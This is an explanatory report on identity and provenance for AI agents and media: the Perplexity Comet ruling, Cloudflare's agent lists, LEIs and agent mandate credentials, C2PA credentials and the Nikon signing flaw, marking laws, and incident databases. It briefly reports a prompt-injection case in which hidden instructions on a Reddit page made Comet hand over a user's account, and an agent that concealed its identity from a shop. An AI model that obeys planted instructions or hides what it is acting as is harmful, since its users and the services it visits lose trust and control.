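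On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Comet, the browser on the user's computer, requests each page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals.

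The court kept its ruling narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges saying they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that a court might decide differently about an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers.

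Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court, and Comet's users can keep shopping on Amazon in the meantime.

### Identification as a way to exclude a rival

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in Amazon's store. An honest user-agent string would therefore have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Perplexity still misled Amazon about what was visiting, but the case shows that a company might refuse to identify its agent to avoid being blocked, even if it isn't committing fraud.

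Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products on Amazon and does not compare prices with other shops, as McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) point out in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*. They filed the brief in support of Perplexity for several organisations, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They argue that companies have used hacking law against price comparison tools for decades, and cite one estimate that the loss of such tools for air fares cost American travellers $7.3 billion a year.

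Websites have also long treated visitors differently depending on which browser they claim to use. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that many browsers imitate others for this reason. The string Chrome sends to identify itself contains terms associated with Firefox and Safari, because older sites withheld features from browsers they did not recognise.

Amazon's security concern is real. The browser company Brave demonstrated that hidden instructions on a Reddit page could make Comet hand over a user's Perplexity account and email. Educated Guesswork doubts that such attacks explain the lawsuit, because criminals already have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers, such as stolen credit cards. Amazon's other complaints were about its control of the shopping experience and the cost to its advertising business, which brought in $17.7 billion in the third quarter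 of 2025. A shop can thus give a good safety reason for refusing an agent it also wants to keep out for commercial reasons, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason was decisive.

The ruling may make private lists more important. If American hacking law does not bar agents that run in a customer's browser, shops will depend more on their terms of service and on technical barriers. Ropes & Gray advises businesses to strengthen both. Many will buy the technical barriers from a company such as Cloudflare, which will have more influence over which agents can use shops' sites.

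### The conflict of interest in a private list

Critics object that the same company sells protection from agents, sells access for agents and decides which agents are acceptable. On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced a plan to block agents by default on new customers' pages with advertisements. The same day, it opened a waiting list for a service that lets website owners charge for any page or dataset behind its network (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Blocking agents from more pages gives their operators more reason to pay for access.

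Cloudflare has other interests in the outcome. Its platform runs automated programs for thousands of customers, and some of those programs visit websites that Cloudflare protects. In July it began a pilot that gives OpenAI information from across its network, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*. OpenAI's agents are subject to Cloudflare's rules, so Cloudflare is judging the conduct of a business partner. Google and Shopify, which also have a stake in how websites treat agents, are backing a newer Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents (Montti, 2026, *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*).

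None of this proves that Cloudflare has refused an agent to make money. Its new default has a plausible reason, since advertisers pay to reach people. Cloudflare has also applied its rules to much larger companies. Since September, websites that block crawlers from collecting training data have also blocked Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers by default, because each company uses one crawler for both search and training. If Cloudflare ran its list purely to please powerful partners, it would probably have exempted them.

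The conflict is still serious because outsiders cannot easily check individual decisions. Anyone can see which agents are in Cloudflare's public directory, but they cannot tell from it which agents Cloudflare refused or removed, or whether it treated similar applicants alike. An independent panel that heard appeals and published its decisions would help, and Cloudflare could set one up while still running the list.

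### The case for leaving lists to companies

Supporters of private lists reply that nobody has to use Cloudflare's. Web Bot Auth is an open proposal, and free software for it is available. The cloud companies Vercel and Amazon Web Services (AWS) check the same signatures. Since November 2025, the web firewall that AWS provides for customers' websites has let verified agents through by default, although Amazon is trying to keep one agent out of its own shop.

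Cloudflare has also published a simple directory format, which it developed with an Amazon team. A directory in this format is a list of links to the files where operators publish their public keys. A university or a hotel association could publish its own list, and websites could adopt it, much as they already share lists of unwelcome bots. An agent would not need new keys for each directory.

The open format makes it easy for website owners to leave Cloudflare's list, but few will. Most small businesses keep the default settings and have no time to compare directories. A new directory would have to persuade websites one at a time, while Cloudflare can change the treatment of an agent on millions of pages with one decision. Open signatures therefore protect against a company that tries to charge for the keys or change the format, but much less against one that decides unfairly whom to list.

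Speed is a better argument for private control. Cloudflare removed Perplexity as soon as it published its findings, while Amazon's lawsuit still had no final judgment in September 2026, ten months after it began. An agent that floods websites with requests can do a lot of damage in that time. But a fast decision does more harm if it is wrong, so it makes sense to let a company suspend an agent at once and have someone else review the decision later.

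### Use by courts and regulators

No court or regulator appears to have used a company's list of approved agents in a published investigation. In the best-documented dispute, Amazon identified the assistant Comet without a list. Its engineers compared network traffic and browser data until they found a pattern that distinguished Comet from ordinary customers. Amazon put its total losses from the affair at well over $260,000, and few small hotels could spend that much on a similar search.

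A list could have made that work unnecessary, but only if Perplexity had signed its requests.

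## Legal Entity Identifiers extended to AI agents

Cloudflare, Visa and Microsoft each decide for themselves how to establish which organisation is behind an agent. Financial regulators already share a system that identifies organisations by a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). More than three million organisations that take part in financial transactions have one. In September 2026 the foundation that coordinates the system published a proposal to extend it to AI agents.

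### Why regulators created the LEI

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, firms that had traded with it struggled to work out how much they stood to lose, according to the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Regulators were also unsure what the failure would mean for everyone else. The industry had no standard way to name the parties to a contract. A bank's records could spell one Lehman subsidiary's name several ways, so its software could not reliably add up the contracts with that subsidiary.

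The Office of Financial Research traces the problem of firms lacking a common identifier back to the 1984 failure of Continental Illinois, a large American bank. Firms left the problem unsolved for so long partly because a common identifier is worth little to the first firm that adopts it. G20 leaders endorsed a global Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system in June 2012, according to the LEI ROC, the committee of public authorities that oversees it.

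### Public oversight and competing issuers

The Regulatory Oversight Committee sets policy. It has more than 65 members, mostly financial regulators, from over 50 countries. It oversees the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit in Basel that accredits issuers, reviews them every year and publishes all the records for free. The issuers, which include stock exchanges, business registries and data companies such as Bloomberg, register organisations and collect the fees. ICANN divides the work on domain names in a similar way, but no committee of regulators oversees it.

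A hotel company that wants an LEI can apply to any issuer accredited for its country. It gives its legal name, address and parent company, and the issuer checks these against a reliable source such as the national business register. The company must confirm the details every year and usually pays a renewal fee.

Fees have fallen sharply. In May 2016 the three largest issuers charged $160 to $219 for a new code, according to the *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. By 2019 organisations in almost every country the FSB reviewed could get a code for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less. GLEIF received $11 of each fee.

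An organisation can keep its code when it moves to another issuer, so customers are not locked in. The system also keeps working when an issuer leaves. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), a newly accredited Croatian issuer took over about 2,200 codes when the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs in 2026. Few of the agent registries described so far could replace an operator this easily. Competition among issuers is uneven, however, and GLEIF ranks China and the United States as the two markets most dominated by a single issuer.

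### How the code exposes typing errors

GLEIF's own LEI is 506700GE1G29325QX363. The last two characters, 63, are check digits, which the issuer calculates from the other 18. Anyone can test the code in three steps:

1. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. Here G becomes 16, E becomes 14, Q becomes 26 and X becomes 33.
2. Read the result as one long number: 5,067,001,614,116,293,252,633,363.
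3. Divide it by 97. A correct code leaves a remainder of 1, as this one does.

If a clerk swaps the 9 and the 3 in the middle and types 506700GE1G23925QX363, the remainder becomes 8 and the software rejects the code. Because 97 is a prime number, mistyping one digit or swapping two neighbouring digits always changes the remainder.

The test misses a few other errors. If the clerk swaps the X with the 3 after it, the code still passes, because both orders become 333 when X is converted to 33. About one in 97 random codes also passes. The test doesn't protect against fraud either, since anyone can copy a real LEI or calculate check digits for an invented one.

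### What happened when regulators required LEIs

Organisations mostly get LEIs because rules require them to. The total passed one million after a rapid rise in late 2017, when European firms were preparing for new securities trading rules, according to National Law Review's *Legal Entity Identifier Regulatory Oversight Committee Issues Second Progress Report* (2018). In Asia the number rose from 66,000 in April 2019 to 377,000 in September 2024. The FSB's *Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2024) attributes most of that growth to China, which made LEIs mandatory in its financial sector. India now has more LEIs than any other country, and GLEIF (2024) linked a jump in registrations there to a new requirement.

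Rules that request an LEI without requiring one achieve much less than rules that require it. Of the 101 rules in the 2019 review, 49 required at least some organisations to have an LEI. Most of the others made it optional or requested it only from organisations that already had one. In the market for privately negotiated derivatives, where the rules were strict, LEIs identified the reporting party for nearly all of the outstanding value in most countries. But only 2% to 7% of all eligible organisations had an LEI in Canada, the EU and the United States, where adoption was highest.

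At the end of June 2026, 3.1 million LEIs belonged to organisations that still existed, but about 1.2 million of them (38%) had lapsed because nobody had renewed them on time. The lapsed share was 26.4% in 2019, according to The OTC Space's *Comments on the FSB’s Recent Report on the Global Legal Entity Identifier*. A lapsed code still identifies the same organisation, but its record may give the wrong address or not show that the organisation has closed or merged.

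China and India show that a rule has to cover renewal as well as registration. In the second quarter of 2026, Chinese organisations failed to renew 97.8% of the codes that GLEIF counted, although they paid no fee when the FSB reviewed prices in 2019. Indian organisations renewed 78.5% of theirs. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEI services, attributes India's renewal rate to its central bank, which tied the codes to companies' continuing dealings with their banks. Only 12 of the jurisdictions in the 2019 review made renewal compulsory for any purpose.

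Cost is a problem in other countries. Many companies told the FSB that regulators and large banks get most of the benefit while the organisations that register, many of them small, pay for the system.

### How supervisors have used LEIs

Regulators told the FSB that they used LEIs to monitor financial risks, add up exposures, study trading networks and track market abuse across institutions and countries. Many reported better data, but only EU members and the United States, which had the most uses for LEIs, also reported savings. This is good evidence of routine use, although it comes from the regulators themselves and gives little indication of how often an LEI changed the outcome of an investigation.

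LEIs have only partly solved the original problem of adding up exposure to a whole corporate group. In 2019, 56% of the ultimate parent companies that organisations reported had no LEI, so regulators could not use the codes to trace those groups to the top. The records also contain some obvious mistakes. Peixoto (2026) found four organisations listed as their own parents and a few ownership shares above 100% in *gleif_ownership*, a dataset built from GLEIF's files.

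### A signed credential for agents

GLEIF has also developed a signed version of the LEI, called the verifiable LEI (vLEI). It lets a company prove its identity online and show that a particular person, such as its chief financial officer, has authority to act for it. Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* describes GLEIF as the root of the system. GLEIF's representatives check the identity of companies that want to issue vLEIs, according to its *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0* (2026).

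GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding one more link, an "Agent Mandate Credential". Suppose a tour operator wants its agent to pay deposits to hotels. Its chief financial officer signs a credential that lets the agent pay listed hotels up to €5,000 each until the end of June. The full chain would look like this:

| Link in the chain | What a check of this link shows |
|---|---|
| GLEIF to issuer | GLEIF has approved the company that issued the tour operator's vLEI |
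| Issuer to organisation | The tour operator is the organisation with this LEI |
| Organisation to authorised person | The signer is the tour operator's chief financial officer |
| Authorised person to agent | The officer gave this agent permission to make certain payments |

The agent sends the chain to the tour operator's payment provider along with each payment instruction. The provider releases the money only after checking every signature, confirming that nobody has revoked the permission, and comparing the amount, payee and date with the permission's terms. The agent never holds the company's banking password, which banks' terms often forbid customers to share.

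The hotel or its own payment provider could check the same chain before accepting a deposit. They would learn which company was paying, who had authorised the agent and whether the payment was within the agent's limits. If a dispute followed, each side would have a signed record.

The company issues the last credential itself, so it can replace or revoke an agent's permission without waiting for an outside issuer. This suits agents that exist for only one short task.

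### What the credential cannot settle

Some checks depend on facts that change after the officer signs, such as whether a payee is now on a sanctions list or how much of a spending limit the agent has used. Other software has to make these checks at the moment of payment. GLEIF lists five candidates to run that software: the payer's bank, the payment network, an identity provider such as GLEIF itself, a payments start-up or the paying company. It does not choose among them and acknowledges that each has reasons to want the job.

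Checks can also be slow. Checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the provider already has the current keys and revocation records, but several seconds if it has to fetch them all. At roughly 28 million consumer purchases a day, one day's checks would take a single server less than a day in the first case and thousands of days in the second. Providers would therefore store copies of the records, which can miss a recent revocation. A bank could fetch fresh records for a €50,000 transfer and accept stored ones for a taxi fare. GLEIF warns that for very small payments between agents, the checks could cost as much as the payment itself.

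GLEIF has not yet defined the exact format of the credential, and payment providers have no standard way to receive it. It is also undecided whether an agent could pass part of its permission to another agent. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a similar chain from an organisation through its officers to an agent, so the idea has some support outside GLEIF.

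Tests so far have been small. In a GLEIF competition in 2025, one team built a prototype that lets a customer verify during a call that a voice agent represents the company it names. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has tested the vLEI with commercial banks in a project on sharing financial data across borders, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*.

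### GLEIF's interest in the proposal

GLEIF has an interest in the proposal's success because LEI registration and renewal fees fund it, and a company would need an LEI before it could give its agents these credentials. In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, GLEIF's chief executive urges companies to adopt organisational identity for agents now (Kech, 2026). The paper's contributors include people from Curvy Protocol, zERC20 and Terminal 3, whose products it presents as examples. It carries a disclaimer that it is not an official GLEIF position.

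GLEIF is a non-profit that charges fees to cover its costs, so it has less to gain than a company selling agents would. As the root, though, it would decide which issuers' credentials count. The oversight committee, which no single government or company controls, is a safeguard against abuse of that power. But its members are mainly experts in financial risk and may have little interest in false hotel bookings or an agent that harasses people.

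### How well LEIs suit agents

The proposal's main strength is that its credential leads to an organisation that an investigator can contact and a claimant can sue. Many agent identifiers lead only to a domain name or a blockchain wallet. If the agent in the Lisbon case had presented this credential, the booking site would have known which company to call on Saturday morning.

A fraudster could still set up a company and buy an LEI for it. By June 2026, issuers had fully confirmed the basic details of 87.9% of organisations against public sources, but a company with confirmed details can be an empty shell. The LEI record also may not show who owns the company. Organisations report a parent only if the parent includes them in its consolidated accounts, so a company owned by one person can correctly report no parent.

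Private individuals cannot get an LEI, although sole traders can. A holidaymaker's agent could present the LEI of the company that supplies it, which would give a hotel someone to complain to without revealing the guest's name. An anonymous developer who runs an agent on a home computer would have no LEI to present. A hotel that accepted only agents with LEIs would exclude that developer, along with many honest people who run their own agents.

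An LEI also contains no information about the model. Kech treats model identifiers as a separate problem and says research on them is promising but not yet in use. Like an ANS certificate, the agent's credential would not prove which software the agent was running, so an investigator would have to ask the company.

The record of LEIs suggests that few companies would adopt agent credentials unless a rule required it. Large payments between businesses are the best place to begin, since many of the companies involved already have LEIs and the cost of checking is small compared with the payment. Britain set a precedent when it decided to require LEIs from May 2025 in payments between financial institutions through CHAPS, its system for high-value transfers. The FSB has suggested introducing such requirements in stages, by type of organisation or size of payment. A rule for agents should also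 require payment providers to refuse lapsed LEIs, so that companies have a reason to renew.

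## Content credentials and the list of trusted signers

Just as GLEIF's proposed credential would show which company sent a payment instruction, content credentials are signed records that show where a picture, recording or document came from and how it has been edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021 by six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. C2PA also keeps the list of authorities whose certificates software should trust when it checks these credentials.

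### From a picture to a trusted signer

Suppose a guest's agent sends a Lisbon hotel a photograph of a flooded bathroom and asks for a refund. The guest made the picture with an AI image generator and cropped it in Photoshop. If both programs support the standard, the hotel could find this out in six steps:

1. The image generator writes statements about the picture, such as the name of the software, the time, and the fact that AI made it.
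2. It computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the picture.
3. It signs the statements and the hash together and attaches a certificate with the matching public key. C2PA calls this package a manifest, and it normally travels inside the file.
4. When the guest crops the picture, Photoshop adds a second manifest with a new hash. This manifest lists the original picture as an "ingredient".
5. The hotel's checking software recomputes the hash and checks the signature.
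6. The software then looks for the authority behind the signer's certificate on C2PA's trust list. If the authority is missing, the signature may be mathematically correct, but the software treats the signer as unknown.

The trust list contains certificate authorities, not individual signers, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains. A separate list covers the authorities that confirm when someone signed a file.

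The hotel would learn which AI service made the picture but not who asked for it. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard leaves out people's names to protect privacy, although some groups are developing extensions that add them. The hotel would have to ask the AI company for that, which may know the user's account.

A valid credential doesn't show that a picture is truthful, since a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. The hash also may not cover the whole file, because C2PA lets signers leave out some parts so that photographers can delete a location later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) used this exception to change the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced the timestamps on signed files without detection.

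Krawetz, one of the critics, created SEAL, a rival to C2PA that *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes as a less prominent alternative. But the demonstrations are specific enough for others to repeat, and C2PA and Google have adopted some of the team's suggestions.

### Who admits signers, and what it costs

C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven organisations on the steering committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic, which sells image verification. TikTok joined in July 2026.

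A seat on the steering committee costs $35,000 a year and general membership costs $5,000, according to the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025). Both also require membership of the Linux Foundation. Contributors pay nothing but have no say in the decisions that need a three-quarters majority. The steering committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs the approval of 75% of its active members. If all eleven are active, a decision needs nine votes, so any three members can block it.

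An earlier version of the charter allowed written appeals against the committee's decisions. Since October 2025, only steering members can appeal, and only over procedural errors.

The steering committee also governs the conformance programme, which admits products and certificate authorities, while a task force handles the daily work (Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025)). Companies can apply without joining C2PA. According to SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, the developer of a product that signs files must sign a legal agreement with C2PA and document how the product formats its manifests, stores its keys and prevents fraudulent signing. If C2PA accepts the product, it issues a letter, which the developer takes to a listed certificate authority. The authority then checks the company's identity and issues the certificate.

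C2PA charges no licence fee for the standard, and each certificate authority sets its own prices. SSL.com, one of the listed authorities, offers one basic certificate free for a year. Cost is therefore unlikely to keep many developers out, but the paperwork could deter a volunteer who maintains a free photo editor.

The more immediate problem is that C2PA may admit products too easily. To start the programme quickly, it first let applicants simply declare that they met the requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues found in April 2026 that certification still rested largely on such declarations, and that nobody examined a product's source code or tested how it worked. An approved product can therefore have a serious flaw that neither C2PA nor the certificate authority has looked for.

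C2PA has an old and a new list of trusted signers. Its public checking site used the old, interim list before the conformance programme, and C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under the interim list remain valid by the old rules, but checking tools don't have to accept them. Two correctly working tools can therefore give different results for the same old photograph.

### The flaw in Nikon's cameras

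Camera makers use the standard to show that a picture is a real photograph. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that could do this, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon later added signing to its Z6 III.

In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that Nikon's Z6 III would sign pictures it had not taken. The camera has a multiple exposure mode, which combines a new shot with an earlier one. Horshack used a file from a camera with no signing feature as the earlier shot, and the Z6 III signed the result. He then wrote software to convert any digital image into Nikon's file format. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the camera signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane after it was converted this way.

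In its answers to the public, C2PA calls faking a credential "infeasible" because it would require breaking current cryptography. Horshack did not have to break any cryptography, because the camera misidentified what it was signing and gave it a genuine signature.

Nikon first suspended its signing service. This stopped photographers from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

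Honest photographers lost their certificates along with Horshack. Nobody seems to have published a count of the genuine photographs affected, and whether each one is accepted depends on the software used to check it. Software that rejects everything signed with a revoked certificate will reject a real news photograph as well as the pug image, while software that ignores revocation will accept both. Nikon could not have separated them with a cut-off date, because the flaw already existed when photographers took the genuine pictures. A newspaper that had kept its original files could examine them and sign them again in its own name, but few private photographers have that option.

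Many checking tools ignored the revocation. heise online's *Photo news* reported that several sites still accepted the false images. By April 2026, months after Nikon had revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the signature on the pug image as valid. Another approved tool, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues note that neither tool showed the user that the certificate had been revoked.

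C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only check it permits is for the software to ask the certificate authority about a particular certificate. The authority can then learn that someone is looking at a file from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues would instead let software download the full list of revoked certificates and search it privately, which C2PA forbids. Their proposal seems better, because C2PA could then require the check with little loss of privacy.

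The case shows why revocation is harder for files than for agents. A revoked agent has to contact a website again before it can do more harm, and the website can check its status then. A signed picture can circulate in thousands of copies for years, and revocation protects only viewers whose software checks for it.

Certificates can also fail without any misconduct. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Federal law requires American officials to keep election records for 22 months.

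### Tests of social media platforms

Most people see pictures on social media, where a credential helps only if the platform reads it and tells them. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

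Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test that October. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

In the newest test, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools on 21 September 2026 to make images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted these from empty accounts on four platforms and checked for labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of their origin.

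| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, 2026 | More than 200 files on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

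Platforms have probably improved, although the tests used different files and the last one was small. The remaining failures are hard to blame on technology. OpenAI, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, sit on C2PA's steering committee. Yet in September TikTok did not label the image or the video from OpenAI, and YouTube did not label the video, though both files had valid credentials. Indicator found that Meta, also on the committee, did not seem to add credentials to pictures from its own meta.ai. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

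Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original metadata. Only TikTok consistently attached a new credential recording its own AI label. Someone who saves a labelled picture from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere will usually pass it on without its history.

Labels were rarer on deepfakes, the realistic fakes that could deceive viewers, where labels matter most. The same researchers examined 400 real posts about subjects such as war, floods and elections, and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Platforms had labelled 14 of them, or 33%. The true share may be lower, because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it. People who set out to deceive can remove a credential or use a tool that never adds one.

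### How a watermark can restore a lost record

A screenshot removes a credential because it copies the picture but not the rest of the file. A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture or sound itself, a faint pattern that software can detect but people don't notice.

A credential usually takes up several kilobytes, which is too much to hide in a picture. The watermark therefore holds a short number, and an online store keeps the full credential under that number. If the hotel received a screenshot of the flooded bathroom, its software could read the number and fetch the credential. Fingerprinting instead leaves the picture unchanged. The software computes a code from the picture's general appearance and searches the store for a close match.

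A restored record gives weaker proof than an attached one. The screenshot's hash will not match the original's, so the software can't confirm that nobody has changed the picture. An attacker could also copy a watermark onto a different picture, which would link that picture to someone else's record. The hotel would have to compare its picture with the stored one.

Each company hides its watermark differently, so a checking tool needs to know which methods exist and how to read each one. C2PA therefore publishes a list of approved watermarking and fingerprinting methods, separate from its lists of certificate authorities and products. Whoever controls this list affects which companies' watermarks other people's software will look for. The operators of the stores of records can see which pictures people look up.

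In the September test, the tools from Google and OpenAI could still detect their own companies' watermarks after the platforms had removed most other signals. Neither company let the public use its detector in 2025. OpenAI now has a public page that checks images and audio for credentials and for SynthID, Google's watermark, but it detects only files from OpenAI's own products. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026 and that it covers four companies. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out that a picture came from some other generator.

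Google bars bulk queries to its watermark detector. This is inconvenient for a newspaper with thousands of pictures to check, but it also hinders attackers, who could otherwise alter a picture repeatedly until the detector stopped finding the watermark.

### Marking laws in the EU, California and China

Three large jurisdictions now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

| | European Union | California | China |
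|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Article 50 of the AI Act | AI Transparency Act | Labelling measures and national standard GB 45438-2025 |
| Status | Applies from 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | AI companies since 2 August 2026, large platforms from January 2027, new cameras from 2028 | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| What the hidden mark must show | That AI made or altered the content | The provider, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier | That AI made the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number |
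| What platforms must do | Reduce serious risks, possibly with labels | Keep credentials and let users see them | Check for hidden marks and tell users |

The EU's duty is the broadest but requires the least information. An investigator could read a mark that complies with the Act and still not know which company's system made the file. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply and includes standard icons for visible labels. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, which is sensible because each has weaknesses.

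Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose it visibly. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the law exempts people acting in a private capacity, and that this exemption could cover a large share of social media users. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists labels as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks but does not strictly require them.

California's hidden mark would be the most useful for tracing because it is the only one of the three that must give the system's version, which China's filings and the EU's database both handle poorly. The act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must also offer a free tool for detecting their own marks.

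California's platform rules address the failures that The Washington Post and Indicator found. From January, large platforms may not knowingly remove credentials that follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA's specification is the obvious candidate, so its members will in practice help decide which credentials the law protects.

China's hidden label is a short entry in the file's metadata. It includes a reference number that lets the provider match the file to its own records, and possibly to a user's account. Platforms that find the label must tell users that AI made the content. If they find no label, they describe the content as possibly AI-made when the uploader declares AI use, and as suspected AI content when only their software detects signs of AI. The standard allows the label to carry a signature but does not require one, so anyone with ordinary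 editing software can delete the label or insert another company's name, although the labelling rules forbid this. Officials do enforce the rules, and in April 2026 they took action against CapCut and two other services.

The three laws do not require software in one place to read the marks from another. A company can satisfy all three by putting several marks in one file. C2PA's format can enclose ordinary metadata, so a Chinese label could go inside a credential or beside it. But a tool built only to look for C2PA credentials will miss a Chinese label, and a Chinese platform has no duty to consult C2PA's trust list.

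The September test is slight evidence of this problem. Files from Kling, a Chinese video generator, carried AI metadata but no C2PA credential, and platforms labelled only one of seven uploads. They labelled all seven from Google's Gemini, whose files carried metadata, a credential and a watermark. Governments could fix much of this by publishing how to read each mark and requiring large platforms to look for all of them, without agreeing on one format.

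### Whether large companies should keep the trust list

C2PA's critics have reason to worry about who runs it. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok make AI tools, own platforms that display the results, or both. They also help govern the programme that judges their products and their competitors'. No regulator supervises the trust list, and the charter gives developers that C2PA rejects no right to appeal.

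Supporters such as the Content Authenticity Initiative, in *Raising the bar for trust*, compare the programme to those that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The comparison is fair for technical compatibility, but being left out can do more harm here. An uncertified headset only fails to connect, while a photographer whose camera or software is missing from the list may look like a forger, especially if people come to expect a credential on every real picture. That would hurt people with old or cheap cameras, including many who record government abuses.

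The other defence is that anyone can use the specification for free and set up a different trust list. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, already keeps a list of verified news publishers, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC has used a certificate on that list to sign its pictures. C2PA (2025) itself refers to other lists of trusted certificates, including the EU's list for electronic signatures, which is backed by law and national supervision. A human rights group or a camera makers' association could also start one.

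A rival list helps only if software uses it. Tools in C2PA's programme must use C2PA's list, and most viewers will accept whatever their phone, browser or social network shows them. Several C2PA steering members own such products. As with Cloudflare's list of approved agents, the open format allows alternatives, but most people stay with the original because it is the default.

C2PA has shown little sign so far of abusing this position. Its members have mostly neglected their own standard, and it has been lenient with applicants. Independent product testing and compulsory revocation checks are therefore more urgent than breaking up its control. The right to appeal to an outside body will matter more as the laws take effect and governments start to depend on credentials. The British government began a trial with some of its own content in October 2026 (Government Communications' *Content Credentials*).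 A government that signs its announcements under C2PA's list would need the consortium's continued approval for the public to see them as genuine. The IPTC list suggests a safer arrangement, in which publishers or public bodies vouch for the signers they know and large platforms have to recognise more than one list.

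## AI incident databases

AI incident databases record harm that AI systems have caused, so that other people can recognise patterns and avoid repeating the harm. The two best-known public ones are the AI Incident Database, run by a small American non-profit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely heavily on press reports. Some governments now require AI companies to report the most serious incidents directly, but the public sees little of what those governments receive.

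### Human editors and an automated monitor

The AI Incident Database began in late 2018. Its founder, McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where airlines and officials study past failures so that they don't recur (*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

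Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage, as when a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. An event in which a robot detects a fault in itself and shuts down usually doesn't count, because the robot's own safeguard worked.

Anyone can submit a public source about an event, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor checks it and adds it to an existing incident record or creates a new one.

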